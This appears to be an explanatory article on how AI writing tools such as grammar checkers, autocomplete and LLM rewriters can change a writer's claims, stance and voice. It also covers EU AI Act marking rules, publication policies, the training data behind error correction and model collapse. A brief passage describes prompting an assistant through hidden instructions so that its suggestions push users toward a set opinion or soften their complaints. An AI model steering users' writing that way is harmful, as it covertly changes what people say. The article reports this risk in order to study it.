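# Writing tools that change what the writer meant: how they do it and how to test for it

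## How writing tools went from correcting words to restructuring sentences

AI writing tools are programs that correct, complete or reword text as a person writes it. Examples include the grammar checker in a word processor, the suggested words that appear in grey as someone types an email, and the button for improving a paragraph. Most of the newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce words. Older tools could change a word or a comma at a time, but an LLM can rewrite a whole passage, sometimes adding a claim the writer never made or stating a claim more firmly than the writer would have.

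Many people now write this way. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, and that writing is among the leading uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing is the most common use at work. According to a Harvard summary of the study, writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two thirds of those asked ChatGPT to work on existing text, such as by editing, critiquing or summarising it. In most of these writing requests, then, the user supplies text that already has a meaning.

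In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat, in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. Over the summer of 2025, requests for some kind of refinement had risen from under 22% of prompts to 28.5%. These figures exclude requests made directly on the page in Word or Outlook, so they probably understate how much rewriting goes on.

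The general public is more divided. When YouGov polled 1,147 US adult citizens in August 2025, 60% said they never used AI to write. A year later, YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reported that this share had fallen to 51%, while the share who used AI to write at least weekly had risen from 12% to 17%. Among the AI users in the 2025 poll, 48% used it to revise specific sentences or phrases and 33% to revise entire documents. People who never use these tools still read text produced with them. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 randomly chosen webpages, which the Pew Research Center collected in July 2026.

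### Four kinds of tool

A rule-based checker looks for patterns that its makers listed in advance. Lorinda Cherry and Nina Macdonald created an early one, Writer's Workbench, at Bell Labs for Unix in the 1970s. One of its programs searched a text for wordy or trite phrases from a stored list and suggested alternatives, and another reported readability scores and sentence statistics. Grammatik brought the idea to home computers in 1981, and in 1992 Microsoft licensed a checker called CorrecText and put it into Word. More advanced checkers also parsed sentences. They looked up each word's part of speech, tried to fit the sentence to a grammar, and flagged problems such as a verb that did not agree with its subject.

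These programs had a poor reputation. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum argued in 2007 that following their advice would usually make a person's prose much worse. But bad advice was easy to spot, because the checker marked a phrase, perhaps offered a replacement, and left the rest of the page unchanged.

A trained corrector learns from examples, typically pairs of sentences in which the second is a person's correction of the first. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, describe two designs. A sequence tagger labels each word in a sentence, with labels such as "keep", "delete" or "replace with this form", and can make only the edits on its list. A sequence-to-sequence model writes out a new sentence, but the mechanism that ties each output word to the input biases it heavily towards copying. Both designs therefore miss errors. They also tend to change only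 the few words where the error is, which suits anyone who wants only the errors fixed.

Autocomplete suggests text the writer has not yet typed. The best documented case is Google's Smart Compose, which finishes sentences in Gmail. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, trained its model on about eight billion English emails, after cleaning, that users had written. After almost every keystroke, the system generates several likely continuations based on what the person has typed so far, the subject line, the previous email, the date and the user's region. It scores each one by the probability the model gives to its words, adjusted for length. It shows the writer only the top continuation, and only if its score exceeds a threshold. The system has to do this within 60 milliseconds nine times out of ten, or the suggestion arrives too late to be useful. By 2019 it was saving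 Gmail's users more than a billion characters of typing a week.

Chen and colleagues also checked how often suggestions from four models matched what a person had written. With the largest of the four, one-word suggestions matched 85% of the time and five-word suggestions 44% of the time. Many of the misses must be trivial ("thanks for the update" against "thanks for your update"). Still, a longer suggestion quite often differs from what the writer was about to type, and a writer who accepts it departs a little from what they intended to write. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reactive Writers* that systems typically offered only one to three words because longer suggestions took time to read and select. With LLMs, suggestions have become longer, and researchers have come to treat the assistant as an active partner in the writing.

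An LLM rewriter takes a passage and an instruction from the user and returns a rewritten passage. It powers the "improve my text" button and is also part of the "canvas" modes that chat tools now offer. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes these modes, which let people edit and rewrite a document in place beside the conversation.

Most of the trouble comes from how the model produces the rewrite. The model takes the instruction and the original as input and calculates, for every word or word fragment it knows, how likely that fragment is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the output, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The model can draw on the original, but a word from it appears in the rewrite only if the model generates that word again. If each correct word in a 100-word email had a 99% chance of coming through unchanged, independently of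 the others, the chance that all 100 would do so is about 37%. In real models the changes aren't independent, and one change can lead to others because each new word has to fit the ones before it. For example, if the writer began a sentence with "I don't think" and the rewrite begins it with "The new policy is", the rest of the sentence has no obvious place for the writer's doubt.

An instruction to fix only the grammar shifts these probabilities but doesn't guarantee that any word will stay the same. Karpo and Chernodub note that LLMs asked simply to correct errors also swap synonyms, polish the style and rephrase clauses in text that had no errors. This is called overcorrection, and it sometimes removes a word that matters. In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), a request to fix grammar led to the removal of "perhaps" from a student's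 conclusion.

Preference training may also lead models to replace hesitant sentences with crisp ones. Developers adjust the model towards outputs that human raters, or models imitating them, score highly. A rater comparing a crisp sentence with a hesitant one could easily favour the crisp one, because the rater has no way to know that the writer hesitated on purpose.

### One sentence, edited three ways

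Suppose a nurse types this to her manager:

> I dont think the new policy is fair to night staff, at least not yet

A **minimal edit** is a correction that fixes a clear error in grammar, spelling or punctuation and leaves all other wording alone. Here it supplies an apostrophe and a full stop:

> I don't think the new policy is fair to night staff, at least not yet.

A **fluency edit** is a rewording that makes a sentence read more naturally, whether or not it contained an error. There was nothing wrong with "is fair to", but an editor with a free hand might prefer:

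> I don't think the new policy treats night staff fairly, at least not yet.

A fussy reader could find a shade of difference even there, since "treats" leans towards how the policy works in practice. Most people, the nurse probably included, would accept it as the same remark. Then comes the version that an LLM might return when the request is to make the sentence clear and concise:

> The new policy is unfair to night staff.

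The rewrite is shorter and has no errors, but it tells the manager something different. It drops "I don't think", which marked the judgement as the nurse's own and left some room for doubt. It changes "not fair" to "unfair", which is stronger, since a policy can fall short of fair without being positively unfair. It also drops "at least not yet", which allowed that the policy might become fair, perhaps after a trial period or a change to the rota. A manager could answer the original by saying when the policy will change, but the rewrite calls for a defence of the policy itself. If the nurse skims the rewrite before sending it, she may not notice that anything is missing, because the topic and her side of the argument are still there.

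### What a rewrite can alter

A sentence's claim is what it presents as true. Removing "at least not yet" changes the claim, because a judgement about the policy as it stands today becomes a judgement with no time limit.

Stance is whether a text agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral towards a proposition, and how strongly. For example, the nurse's sentence mildly disagrees that the new policy is fair to night staff, while the rewrite flatly disagrees. The definition includes strength because a test that only sorted texts into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" would label both "disagree" and report no change.

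Voice is the set of habits in wording, rhythm and formality that make a text sound like its writer. An edit can remove it without changing the claim. "It is my view that the new policy is not, at present, fair to night staff" preserves nearly everything the nurse meant, but she would never have typed it to a manager she sees every morning. Abdulhai and colleagues found that LLM edits often remove colloquialisms and anecdotes, which give a student essay much of its voice.

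Finally, readers infer things about the writer. The missing apostrophe might suggest someone in a hurry at the end of a shift, or someone with little schooling. The flat accusation might suggest someone angry, or someone speaking for a union. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured such impressions by having readers rate paragraphs on 29 attributes covering the writer's apparent opinions, skill, personality, emotions and background. A correction that leaves both claim and stance alone can still change these impressions, because readers judge the writer partly by spelling and polish.

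Researchers often use embeddings to compare a draft with its rewrite. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The distance between the two embeddings roughly measures how much the draft changed. It does not show whether the claim, the stance or only the voice changed, and removing a word like "yet" may barely affect it.

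### Why the useful ability is also the risky one

Restructuring sentences is a dual-use capability, meaning that it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Someone writing in a second language may badly need it because correcting individual words won't make her draft clear. To help her, the LLM has to write new sentences for what the draft seems to mean. It can just as easily write sentences that say something close to, but not quite, what she meant, and they will read equally well.

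This can happen unintentionally, but it also takes little effort to do on purpose. For their experiment, Bhat and colleagues prompted an ordinary language model to suggest text with a definite opinion on whether social media is good or bad for society. The suggestions appeared at the cursor, as in everyday email programs. A company that wanted milder complaints about its night shifts could try something similar by adding a line to its email assistant's hidden instructions.

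Letting writers review and change a tool's output may not be enough to protect their meaning. Röttger and colleagues asked people to edit an AI-generated paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and people made edits in only 23% of cases. Perhaps the other paragraphs were already right, or close enough. But the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt fully in control because they could always edit the final text, and they did not notice the assistant's influence on what they had written. A writer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a tool has kept her meaning. Limiting the tool to minimal edits would remove much of the risk, but it would do little to help a writer with a tangled draft.

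## Deciding which changes a tool may make

Whether an edit is a fault depends on what the writer asked for. If the nurse asks for a one-line summary of a long complaint, the tool may drop a detail, but it shouldn't delete "at least not yet" when she presses a grammar button. So anyone testing a writing tool has to decide, before looking at its output, which changes it may make.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must mark text that their AI systems generate or alter, but they may leave lightly edited text unmarked. Someone then has to decide when an edit stops being light. EU lawmakers wanted to help readers recognise AI text rather than to protect writers, so their rule can't settle which edits are faithful to what the writer meant. It is still a good place to start, because it distinguishes between the kinds of edit that writing tools make.

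### Where the AI Act draws the line

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies to providers, meaning the companies and other bodies that offer an AI system under their own name. If a system generates or manipulates text, its provider must mark the output in a form that software can read and provide a way to detect it. The provider is exempt to the extent that the system either performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's text or its meaning.

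The Act leaves both phrases vague, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained them in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (C(2026) 5054), published on 20 July 2026. Under the guidelines, standard editing prepares existing content for publication or distribution, for instance through small edits to grammar and readability, and generates nothing new. An edit goes beyond standard editing when it materially changes the content in a way that affects "meaning, style or intent". Whether an alteration is substantial depends on the same three considerations and on the format and type of content, and the Commission wants this judged case by case.

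The examples are more useful to a tester than the definitions, and the Commission revised the examples heavily. The draft it published for consultation in May listed far fewer kinds of text edit (European Commission, 2026).

| Kind of edit | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Exempt | Exempt |
| Minor stylistic polishing | Not listed | Exempt if substance, meaning, style and messaging stay the same |
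| Change of tone | Not listed | Not listed |
| Paraphrase or rewriting | Not listed | Needs marking if it changes style, structure and meaning beyond minor correction |
| Summary | Needs marking | Needs marking |
| Translation | Needs marking | Exempt |

The Commission reversed its position on translation. The law firm Covington (2026) reported that the draft counted translation as a substantive change, while *EU AI Act Update*, from another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, lists it among the exemptions in the final version. The result is odd for anyone concerned with meaning, because a provider must mark even an accurate summary of the nurse's email but may leave a poor translation of it unmarked. Translating the email means replacing every word she wrote and choosing how strong a word to use for "fair".

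Changes of tone are harder to classify. Many tools have a button for making a message friendlier or more professional, but the Commission's examples don't mention this. Its general test includes style and intent, which suggests that a noticeable change of tone goes beyond standard editing. But its example of paraphrase describes rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning, which suggests that all three must change. The stiff version of the nurse's sentence, "It is my view that the new policy is not, at present, fair to night staff", changes her style but hardly her meaning. The provider should mark it under the general test, but probably needn't under the paraphrase example.

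The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so it may eventually have to decide. In its covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the European Commission approved the wording but put off formal adoption until every language version was ready, so the guidelines did not apply from the day of publication.

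### The nurse's sentence under these rules

Adding the apostrophe and the full stop is grammar correction, which is clearly exempt. Changing "is fair to night staff" to "treats night staff fairly" looks like minor stylistic polishing, so it is almost certainly exempt. Changing the sentence to "The new policy is unfair to night staff" restructures it and removes the nurse's doubt and her time limit, so on a natural reading it is rewriting that needs a mark.

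A provider could still argue that the change is too small to be substantial, since the topic and the side the nurse takes are the same. The Commission sets no threshold that would settle this. Counting words wouldn't help much, because dropping just four, "at least not yet", changes the claim.

The marking rule does not cover all autocomplete. The European Commission excludes very short outputs, including single words, so a one-word suggestion needs no mark, even if the word is a judgment such as "unfair". A tool that suggests whole sentences is generating new content, which the exemption for editing is unlikely to cover.

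Most current tools can do several of these things, so the Commission looks at the output, not the name of the feature. If a system can both write new text and make minor corrections, its provider need not mark text that received only minor corrections. To use this exemption, the provider needs some way to tell whether each rewrite changed the meaning, which an outside tester also wants to know. Marking everything the LLM returns would be simpler, but readers could not then tell from the mark whether the tool had corrected a comma or replaced an argument.

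### What a mark tells the reader

A mark may be a watermark, such as a statistical pattern in word choice that software can detect, or metadata attached to a file. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on the subject in June 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a layered approach for companies that sign the code, with digitally signed metadata as one layer. The Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from regulators.

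The marking duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the EU market by then had until 2 December to comply, a grace period that has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

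The mark does very little, though, for a writer worried about her meaning. It records that AI generated or altered the text, and a reader must run a detector to learn this. The European Commission does not require providers to keep a history of modifications. If the nurse's manager checked her email, he might learn that AI had been used on it, but not that she had written "at least not yet".

### Published text and human review

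Article 50(4) puts a separate duty on deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Deployers who publish text that AI generated or manipulated must disclose this if the text is meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The disclosure must be visible to an ordinary reader without special software.

The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and scientific or cultural developments open to debate. It interprets "published" more narrowly, excluding private professional correspondence and internal company messages, so the rule doesn't cover the nurse's email. If her hospital rewrote the complaint with AI and posted it on its public website in a report about staffing, the rule could apply to the hospital.

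Deployers are exempt from the duty if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard for the review, a person with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Running a spellchecker or approving the text at a glance is not enough.

The exception does not cover text that AI reformulates after an editor has approved it. A newspaper that puts approved articles through an "improve" button just before publication must therefore label them or, presumably, have an editor review them again.

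The Commission lists a human-reviewed translation as one example of text that qualifies for this exception. This implies that an unreviewed AI translation of a public-interest article needs a visible label, even though the AI provider need not give it a machine-readable mark.

Human review protects meaning better than a mark does, because someone has to read the text carefully. But the reviewer checks the text against the facts, and the exception doesn't require her to compare it with the writer's draft or ask the writer anything. An editor who knew the rota well might agree that the policy is unfair to night staff and approve the rewrite. Readers would then see neither the nurse's reservation nor a label.

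### The argument that the law leaves a gap

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that LLMs shifted posts on contested topics even when told to preserve the meaning. They argue that EU law does not stop a tool from tilting its users' opinions in this way.

Under the Act, companies that make general-purpose AI models must document how they tested them, but Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether these companies must test for rewrites that push opinions one way. Makers of the largest models must also assess "systemic risks", and the researchers doubt that a slant in users' posts would count as one. The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended to influence elections or voting, but a button for improving posts has no such stated purpose.

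The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess and reduce risks to freedom of expression and civic discourse, among other things. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased rewriting could harm both. They also say that researchers have not yet shown that it does, and that judges might not accept a post rewritten with a bias as a systemic risk.

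They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since August 2026. They also discuss Article 50(2) only in a footnote, although it is the provision that most directly concerns whether AI changed the meaning of a user's text. A close reading of it still supports their conclusion, because a provider that marks its output has met its duty under Article 50(2), however much the output differs from what the user meant.

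Lawmakers did not close the gap either when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which puts that route further off. It also allowed providers and deployers of other AI systems to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, where necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. Political opinions are sensitive data in EU law, so the change could help a company check whether its tool treats left-wing and right-wing users alike. But the amendment expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

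The same amendment gives the AI Office, a regulator within the Commission, sole authority under the Act over the providers of AI built into very large platforms. The Office can demand access to such a system and an explanation of how it works. This should make it easier to investigate a rewriting button on a social network, but the Office would still need to identify a duty the company had broken.

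Consumer law offers a more promising argument, which Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss. The European Commission points out that EU law already forbids traders to mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics. If a company sells a button that "only fixes grammar" and the button regularly deletes words like "perhaps", a customer would have at least an arguable complaint. But the complaint would be that the company broke a promise, and a company that calls its button "Improve" has promised almost nothing. The nurse might not be able to bring a complaint at all if the hospital bought the software.

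Tsirtsis and colleagues are right on the main point. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act contains a general duty to keep a user's opinion intact, and the arguments for inferring one are untested.

### How conferences and publishers treat polishing

Academic organisers faced a similar question when ChatGPT arrived, and they mostly trusted authors to keep control of the meaning. In 2023 the machine-learning conference ICML banned papers containing LLM-generated text unless the text was part of an experiment, but it let authors use an LLM to edit or polish their own writing.

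ACL, a leading conference on language technology, grouped paraphrasing and polishing with spellcheckers in its 2023 policy and did not ask authors to disclose tools that helped only with language. But its organisers warned that authors who weren't fluent enough to notice when a tool's wording didn't match their intended ideas might be better off with simpler, more accurate English. The publisher Springer Nature adopted a similar exemption for "AI-assisted copy editing" and explicitly included corrections of tone.

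These policies allow more than the Commission's exemption does, since the Commission would want to know whether a paraphrase had changed the style or meaning before letting it go unmarked. They also depend on the author noticing when something has changed. That works least well for the people the ACL warning is about, authors writing in a second language, who have the most to gain from the tool.

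### Setting the limits for each button

A tester can set stricter limits than any of these rules, and should set them separately for each button. The sensible limit for a grammar button is minimal edits. A polishing button may also make fluency edits, as long as the claim and the stance stay the same. A rewriting button may change nearly all the wording, but it shouldn't add or drop a claim unless the user asks. A tone button needs the most careful instructions. "I wonder whether the new policy could be fairer to night staff" is friendlier than the nurse's sentence, but it turns a mild objection into a suggestion.

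By this standard, a grammar button crosses the line as soon as it deletes "I don't think" or "at least not yet", because neither phrase contains an error beyond the missing apostrophe. Smaller edits can cross it too. Suppose the nurse writes:

> The new policy is unfair to night staff who work alone.

If the tool adds a comma after "staff", the sentence means that all night staff work alone and that the policy is unfair to all of them. The software might well log this as a punctuation fix, and a tester who counted changed words would find none. But the original was correct, so the comma is an overcorrection and breaks the rule.

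Some real errors can't be fixed safely. If the nurse types "The new policy are unfair to night staff", the tool could change "are" to "is" or "policy" to "policies". Both edits are minimal and grammatical, but with the first she objects to one policy and with the second to several. The surrounding email may show which she meant. If it doesn't, the tool should underline the error and let her choose.

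## Choosing the text that trains the tool

A trained correction tool learns from its examples both what to change and what to replace it with. If the people who corrected those examples deleted hedges along with misspellings, the tool will tend to delete hedges too. A company that wants its grammar button to make only minimal edits therefore has to start with training text that was itself minimally edited.

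When a tool is built on an LLM, developers first train the model on a large collection of general text, mostly from the web, and usually apply preference training later. To make a dedicated corrector, they also train it on pairs of original and corrected sentences. These pairs most directly affect what the tool edits.

### Learner sentences and their corrections

Many of the pairs come from Lang-8, a website where language learners corrected each other's writing. According to *A Simple Recipe for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (Rothe, Mallinson and colleagues, 2021), the collection covers 80 languages, with more than a million pairs each for English and Japanese. Nobody controlled how the volunteers worked, and many of their corrections are wrong, incomplete or reword more than necessary. In one pair, a learner wrote "It is cloudy or rainy recently" and a volunteer changed it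 to "It's been cloudy and rainy recently". The tense needed fixing, but "or" was not a grammatical error, and changing it to "and" slightly changed the meaning.

*Towards standardizing Korean Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) notes that in some entries in the Korean part of Lang-8, volunteers answered a question about the language instead of correcting the sentence.

*A Self-Refinement Strategy for Noise Reduction in Grammatical Error Correction* (Mita, Kiyono and colleagues, 2020) estimates the noise in three collections of corrected sentences. An expert reviewed 300 sentences from each and changed about 35% of the words in the samples from Lang-8, 37% in those from the training data of a 2019 grammar correction competition, and 42% in those from EFCamDat, which has more than two million pairs.

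These figures overstate the number of errors, because the expert cleaning the data also polished sentences that were already correct. In one case, a learner wrote "I will make a poet to kill this pain", and the existing correction changed "poet" to "poem". The expert's version was "I will write a poem to get rid of this pain", which is blander. In another, the expert turned a garbled note about a "potential customer show site visit" into a request to "escort potential customers to site visits", adding a claim about escorting that the learner had not made.

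Mita and colleagues then cleaned the collections automatically. They trained a model on the noisy pairs, ran it over the existing corrections, and kept each new version that a separate language model scored as at least as probable as the old one. Cleaning EFCamDat this way raised a corrector's F0.5 on a standard test from 40.3 to 48.4. F0.5 is a score out of 100 that penalises needless edits more than missed errors. After training on the cleaned data, the corrector also seemed more likely to make fluency edits. This improves a polishing button but could make a grammar button worse even as its score rises.

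### What a model learns from a bad pair

Suppose a learner writes:

> I think maybe the new rota are unfair.

A volunteer in a hurry corrects it to:

> The new rota is unfair.

During training, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of the correction, given the learner's sentence, then adjusts the model to make the correction more probable. In symbols, it minimises the average of −log p(Y | X) over all pairs, where X is the learner's sentence and Y is the correction. The volunteer changed "are" to "is" because "are" was wrong, and dropped "I think maybe" out of preference. The formula doesn't distinguish between these edits, so training makes the model a little more likely to make both.

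One such pair among two million has almost no effect on the model. But if volunteers dropped "I think maybe" from 30% of the sentences that contained it, a well-trained model would give roughly a 30% probability to dropping it. A tool that always picks the most probable next word would then usually keep the phrase. If the volunteers had dropped it 60% of the time, the same tool would usually delete it. The switch would be less abrupt in practice, because the rest of the sentence also affects the probabilities, but an edit that volunteers make only slightly more than half the time can still become one that the tool makes nearly every time.

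### Cleaned data and artificial errors

Because Lang-8 was noisy, Rothe and colleagues at Google discarded the volunteers' corrections and had their best model write new ones. They released the result as cLang-8, with 2.4 million English pairs. The new corrections differ from the learners' sentences by about 10 words in 100, compared with about 15 for the volunteers' corrections. Deletions fell the most, which may mean that the new corrections remove less of what the learner said. On the test from the 2019 competition, known as BEA-2019, a mid-sized model scored 69.38 when trained on cLang-8 and 59.14 when trained on the original Lang-8.

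They also tried keeping the volunteers' corrections and discarding the half that a model rated least probable. The remaining corrections changed only about one word in 100. The score was 59.95, barely better than with no cleaning, probably because the data had so few errors left for the model to learn from. Choosing the pairs with the fewest changes is therefore a poor way to build a careful corrector.

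cLang-8 has faults of its own. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) used it because few collections are as large, but describes even the cleaned version as noisy and inconsistent. It also replaces the habits of thousands of volunteers with those of one model. If that model tends to remove "maybe", there are no human corrections left in the collection to counteract it.

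Developers can also start from correct sentences and damage them. Rothe and colleagues took sentences from web pages in 101 languages and had a program delete or swap words and characters, insert characters, and change capital letters. They then trained the model to restore the originals. They left about 2% of the sentences undamaged so the model would learn that some sentences need no correction.

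This method helps preserve meaning because the target is a published sentence that no corrector has paraphrased. But if the program deletes "at least not yet" from the nurse's sentence, the model must learn to put back a reservation that nothing in the damaged version suggests. Enough examples like this could train a tool to add claims. Artificial errors also don't match the mistakes that people make, so developers usually train the model on human corrections afterwards, as Rothe and colleagues did for the model that produced cLang-8.

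Correcting names is especially risky. *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023), which includes work on Icelandic, reports that some correctors changed a misspelt place name into the name of a different place. It also warns that such tools could, intentionally or not, make discourse more uniform or limit freedom of expression.

### Training on sentences that need no edit

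One way to discourage needless edits is to include sentences that are already correct in the training data. For years, developers often removed them instead. *A Neural Grammatical Error Correction System Built On Better Pre-training* (2019) used only the Lang-8 pairs in which the correction differed from the original, which left 575,000 out of 1.11 million. This made sense at the time, because correctors trained from scratch missed many errors, and removing the unchanged pairs made them correct more. LLMs, however, already change too much.

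Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, tested whether the practice should change too. They trained Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter LLM from Google, on three versions of a dataset that combined two collections of corrected English. The dataset had about 63,000 pairs, each made up of an original sentence and its correction. The first version contained only the pairs whose original had errors. The second contained all the pairs as published, about a third of which needed no edit. The third added a pair in which the corrected sentence was also the original, so "Alice have a cat" was paired with "Alice has a cat", and "Alice has a cat" was also paired with itself.

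In the results below, precision is the percentage of the model's edits that match those of a human corrector, and recall is the percentage of the human's edits that the model also made.

| Training data | Sentences needing an edit | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.74 | 58.79 | 60.34 |
| All pairs as published | 65–69% | 68.99 | 57.12 | 66.24 |
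| Corrected sentences added as originals | 40–41% | 71.42 | 53.42 | 66.92 |

Restoring the error-free sentences reduced the share of edits that didn't match the human's from about 39 in 100 to 31, and the model missed only slightly more errors. Adding the extra copies lowered the share to about 29 in 100 but caused a larger increase in missed errors.

Staruch and colleagues then changed the order of training. In the final stage, they showed the model only sentences with errors, then only correct ones, so that the last thing it learned was to leave text alone. They controlled the strength of this effect with the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. Raising a low rate fivefold increased precision from about 65 to 79 but cut recall from 58 to 32, which means the model left two thirds of the errors uncorrected.

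A rate in between gave the best balance. A larger Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, trained on the same schedule, scored an F0.5 of 78.70 on the BEA-2019 test, the highest for any single model at the time. In September 2026 Karpo and Chernodub still listed it as the best single model trained for the task, although they came within 0.38 points of its score by giving detailed instructions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose LLM.

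This is the best evidence that the choice of training sentences can restrain an LLM's editing. But the experiments covered only English, the learning rate needs careful tuning for each new model, and on an older test the 27-billion-parameter model scored below some rivals. The score also measures agreement with human correctors, not whether the edits preserved the meaning. The model's precision was 82%, so about 18 in 100 of its edits were ones the human had not made, and any of these could have changed the meaning, for example by deleting a "perhaps".

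The human corrections weren't perfect either. While preparing the data, Staruch and colleagues asked another LLM, Llama 3, to fix only the spacing in the corrected sentences, but it made other changes in 6% to 8% of them. The researchers checked samples of these changes by hand and found that 72% to 81% fixed errors the human corrector had missed, while around one in ten was a mistake. They estimate that at least about 5% of the published corrections are wrong. A developer who adds unchanged sentences should therefore check them first, since some contain errors that nobody noticed.

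### Low-quality web text

General training text affects a rewriter less directly. The model learns from it which words usually follow others, including how often people hedge and which constructions are normal. But most experiments on the quality of this text have tested abilities other than rewriting.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, gave four LLMs further training on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined "junk" posts in two ways, by engagement and by content. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments) and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while the comparison posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. For the content definition, an LLM checked posts for clickbait, exaggeration and superficial topics.

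Junk defined by engagement lowered scores more than junk defined by content. On a test of school-level science questions, the version of Llama 3 trained only on the comparison posts scored 72.1, and the version trained only on junk scored 57.2. On a task that required tracking values through a long text, the score fell even further, from 86.3 to 22.4. With junk defined by content, the science score fell less, from 76.6 to 67.7, and replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts recovered the loss. Llama 3 scored 77.2 on the science questions without training on either kind of post, so even the long, unpopular posts did some harm.

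Further training on ordinary instructions repaired only part of the damage. On the science test, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original.

None of these tests measured rewriting. A model that loses track of details in a long text could plausibly also drop a condition from the third paragraph of a complaint when rewriting it, but Xing and colleagues didn't test that. They also trained small models on nothing but tweets before retraining them to follow instructions, and no sensible developer would build a writing assistant that way. Their study is a good reason to check a model again after updating it on social media posts, but it provides little evidence about whether the model will keep a phrase like "at least not yet" when it rewrites a text.

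### Training on text that models wrote

As AI writing spreads across the web, it ends up in the training text of later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed what can happen when it replaces all the human text. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for several generations. The later models became markedly worse at predicting the real articles, and they produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. The researchers call this model collapse.

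Rare wordings disappear first when a model is trained on text generated by another model. Suppose a phrase appears in one sentence in 10,000, and a model that has learned this rate exactly generates 5,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. If none does, a second model that learns only from those sentences and copies their frequencies can never produce the phrase. A real language model might still assemble it from familiar words, but would be less likely to than if the phrase had been in its training text.

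In that experiment, keeping a random 10% of the original text in each round reduced the damage to a minor loss. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on new text replacing the old, which is unrealistic because text accumulates on the web. They trained a series of small models on simple children's stories. Performance got steadily worse when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or improved when the output was added to all the earlier data.

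They also proved the point for a simple mathematical model. If each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the error added at generation i is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded.

But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that served as the "real" text. The language experiment therefore shows that keeping the original data prevents a decline, but not that the original data must be human writing. In the experiment with images of faces, the model lost some variety even with accumulated data. It stopped generating minor details such as glasses.

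Later researchers disagree about how much mixing helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one analysis in which collapse persists despite mixing real and generated data. It also cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently high share of real data is critical. Part of the dispute is over the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse only if the error keeps growing, but a writer might object to any permanent loss of unusual phrasing.

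The accumulation experiments are closer to how developers build models, especially as Chavda found signs of AI writing on only about one webpage in ten. Blaming model collapse when a tool turns "not fair, at least not yet" into "unfair" would be an extrapolation. Some evidence even suggests that one round of machine-written text can help correction tools. Correctors trained on cLang-8, which consists of a model's corrections, were much better than those trained on the human corrections, although each of the model's corrections started from a sentence that a real learner wrote.

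### Whose English counts as good

Developers filter their training text to remove junk, but filtering carries a different risk. A quality filter is a program that scores each document and discards the low-scoring ones. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from a random sample of the web. A document scored well if its words resembled those of the approved sources.

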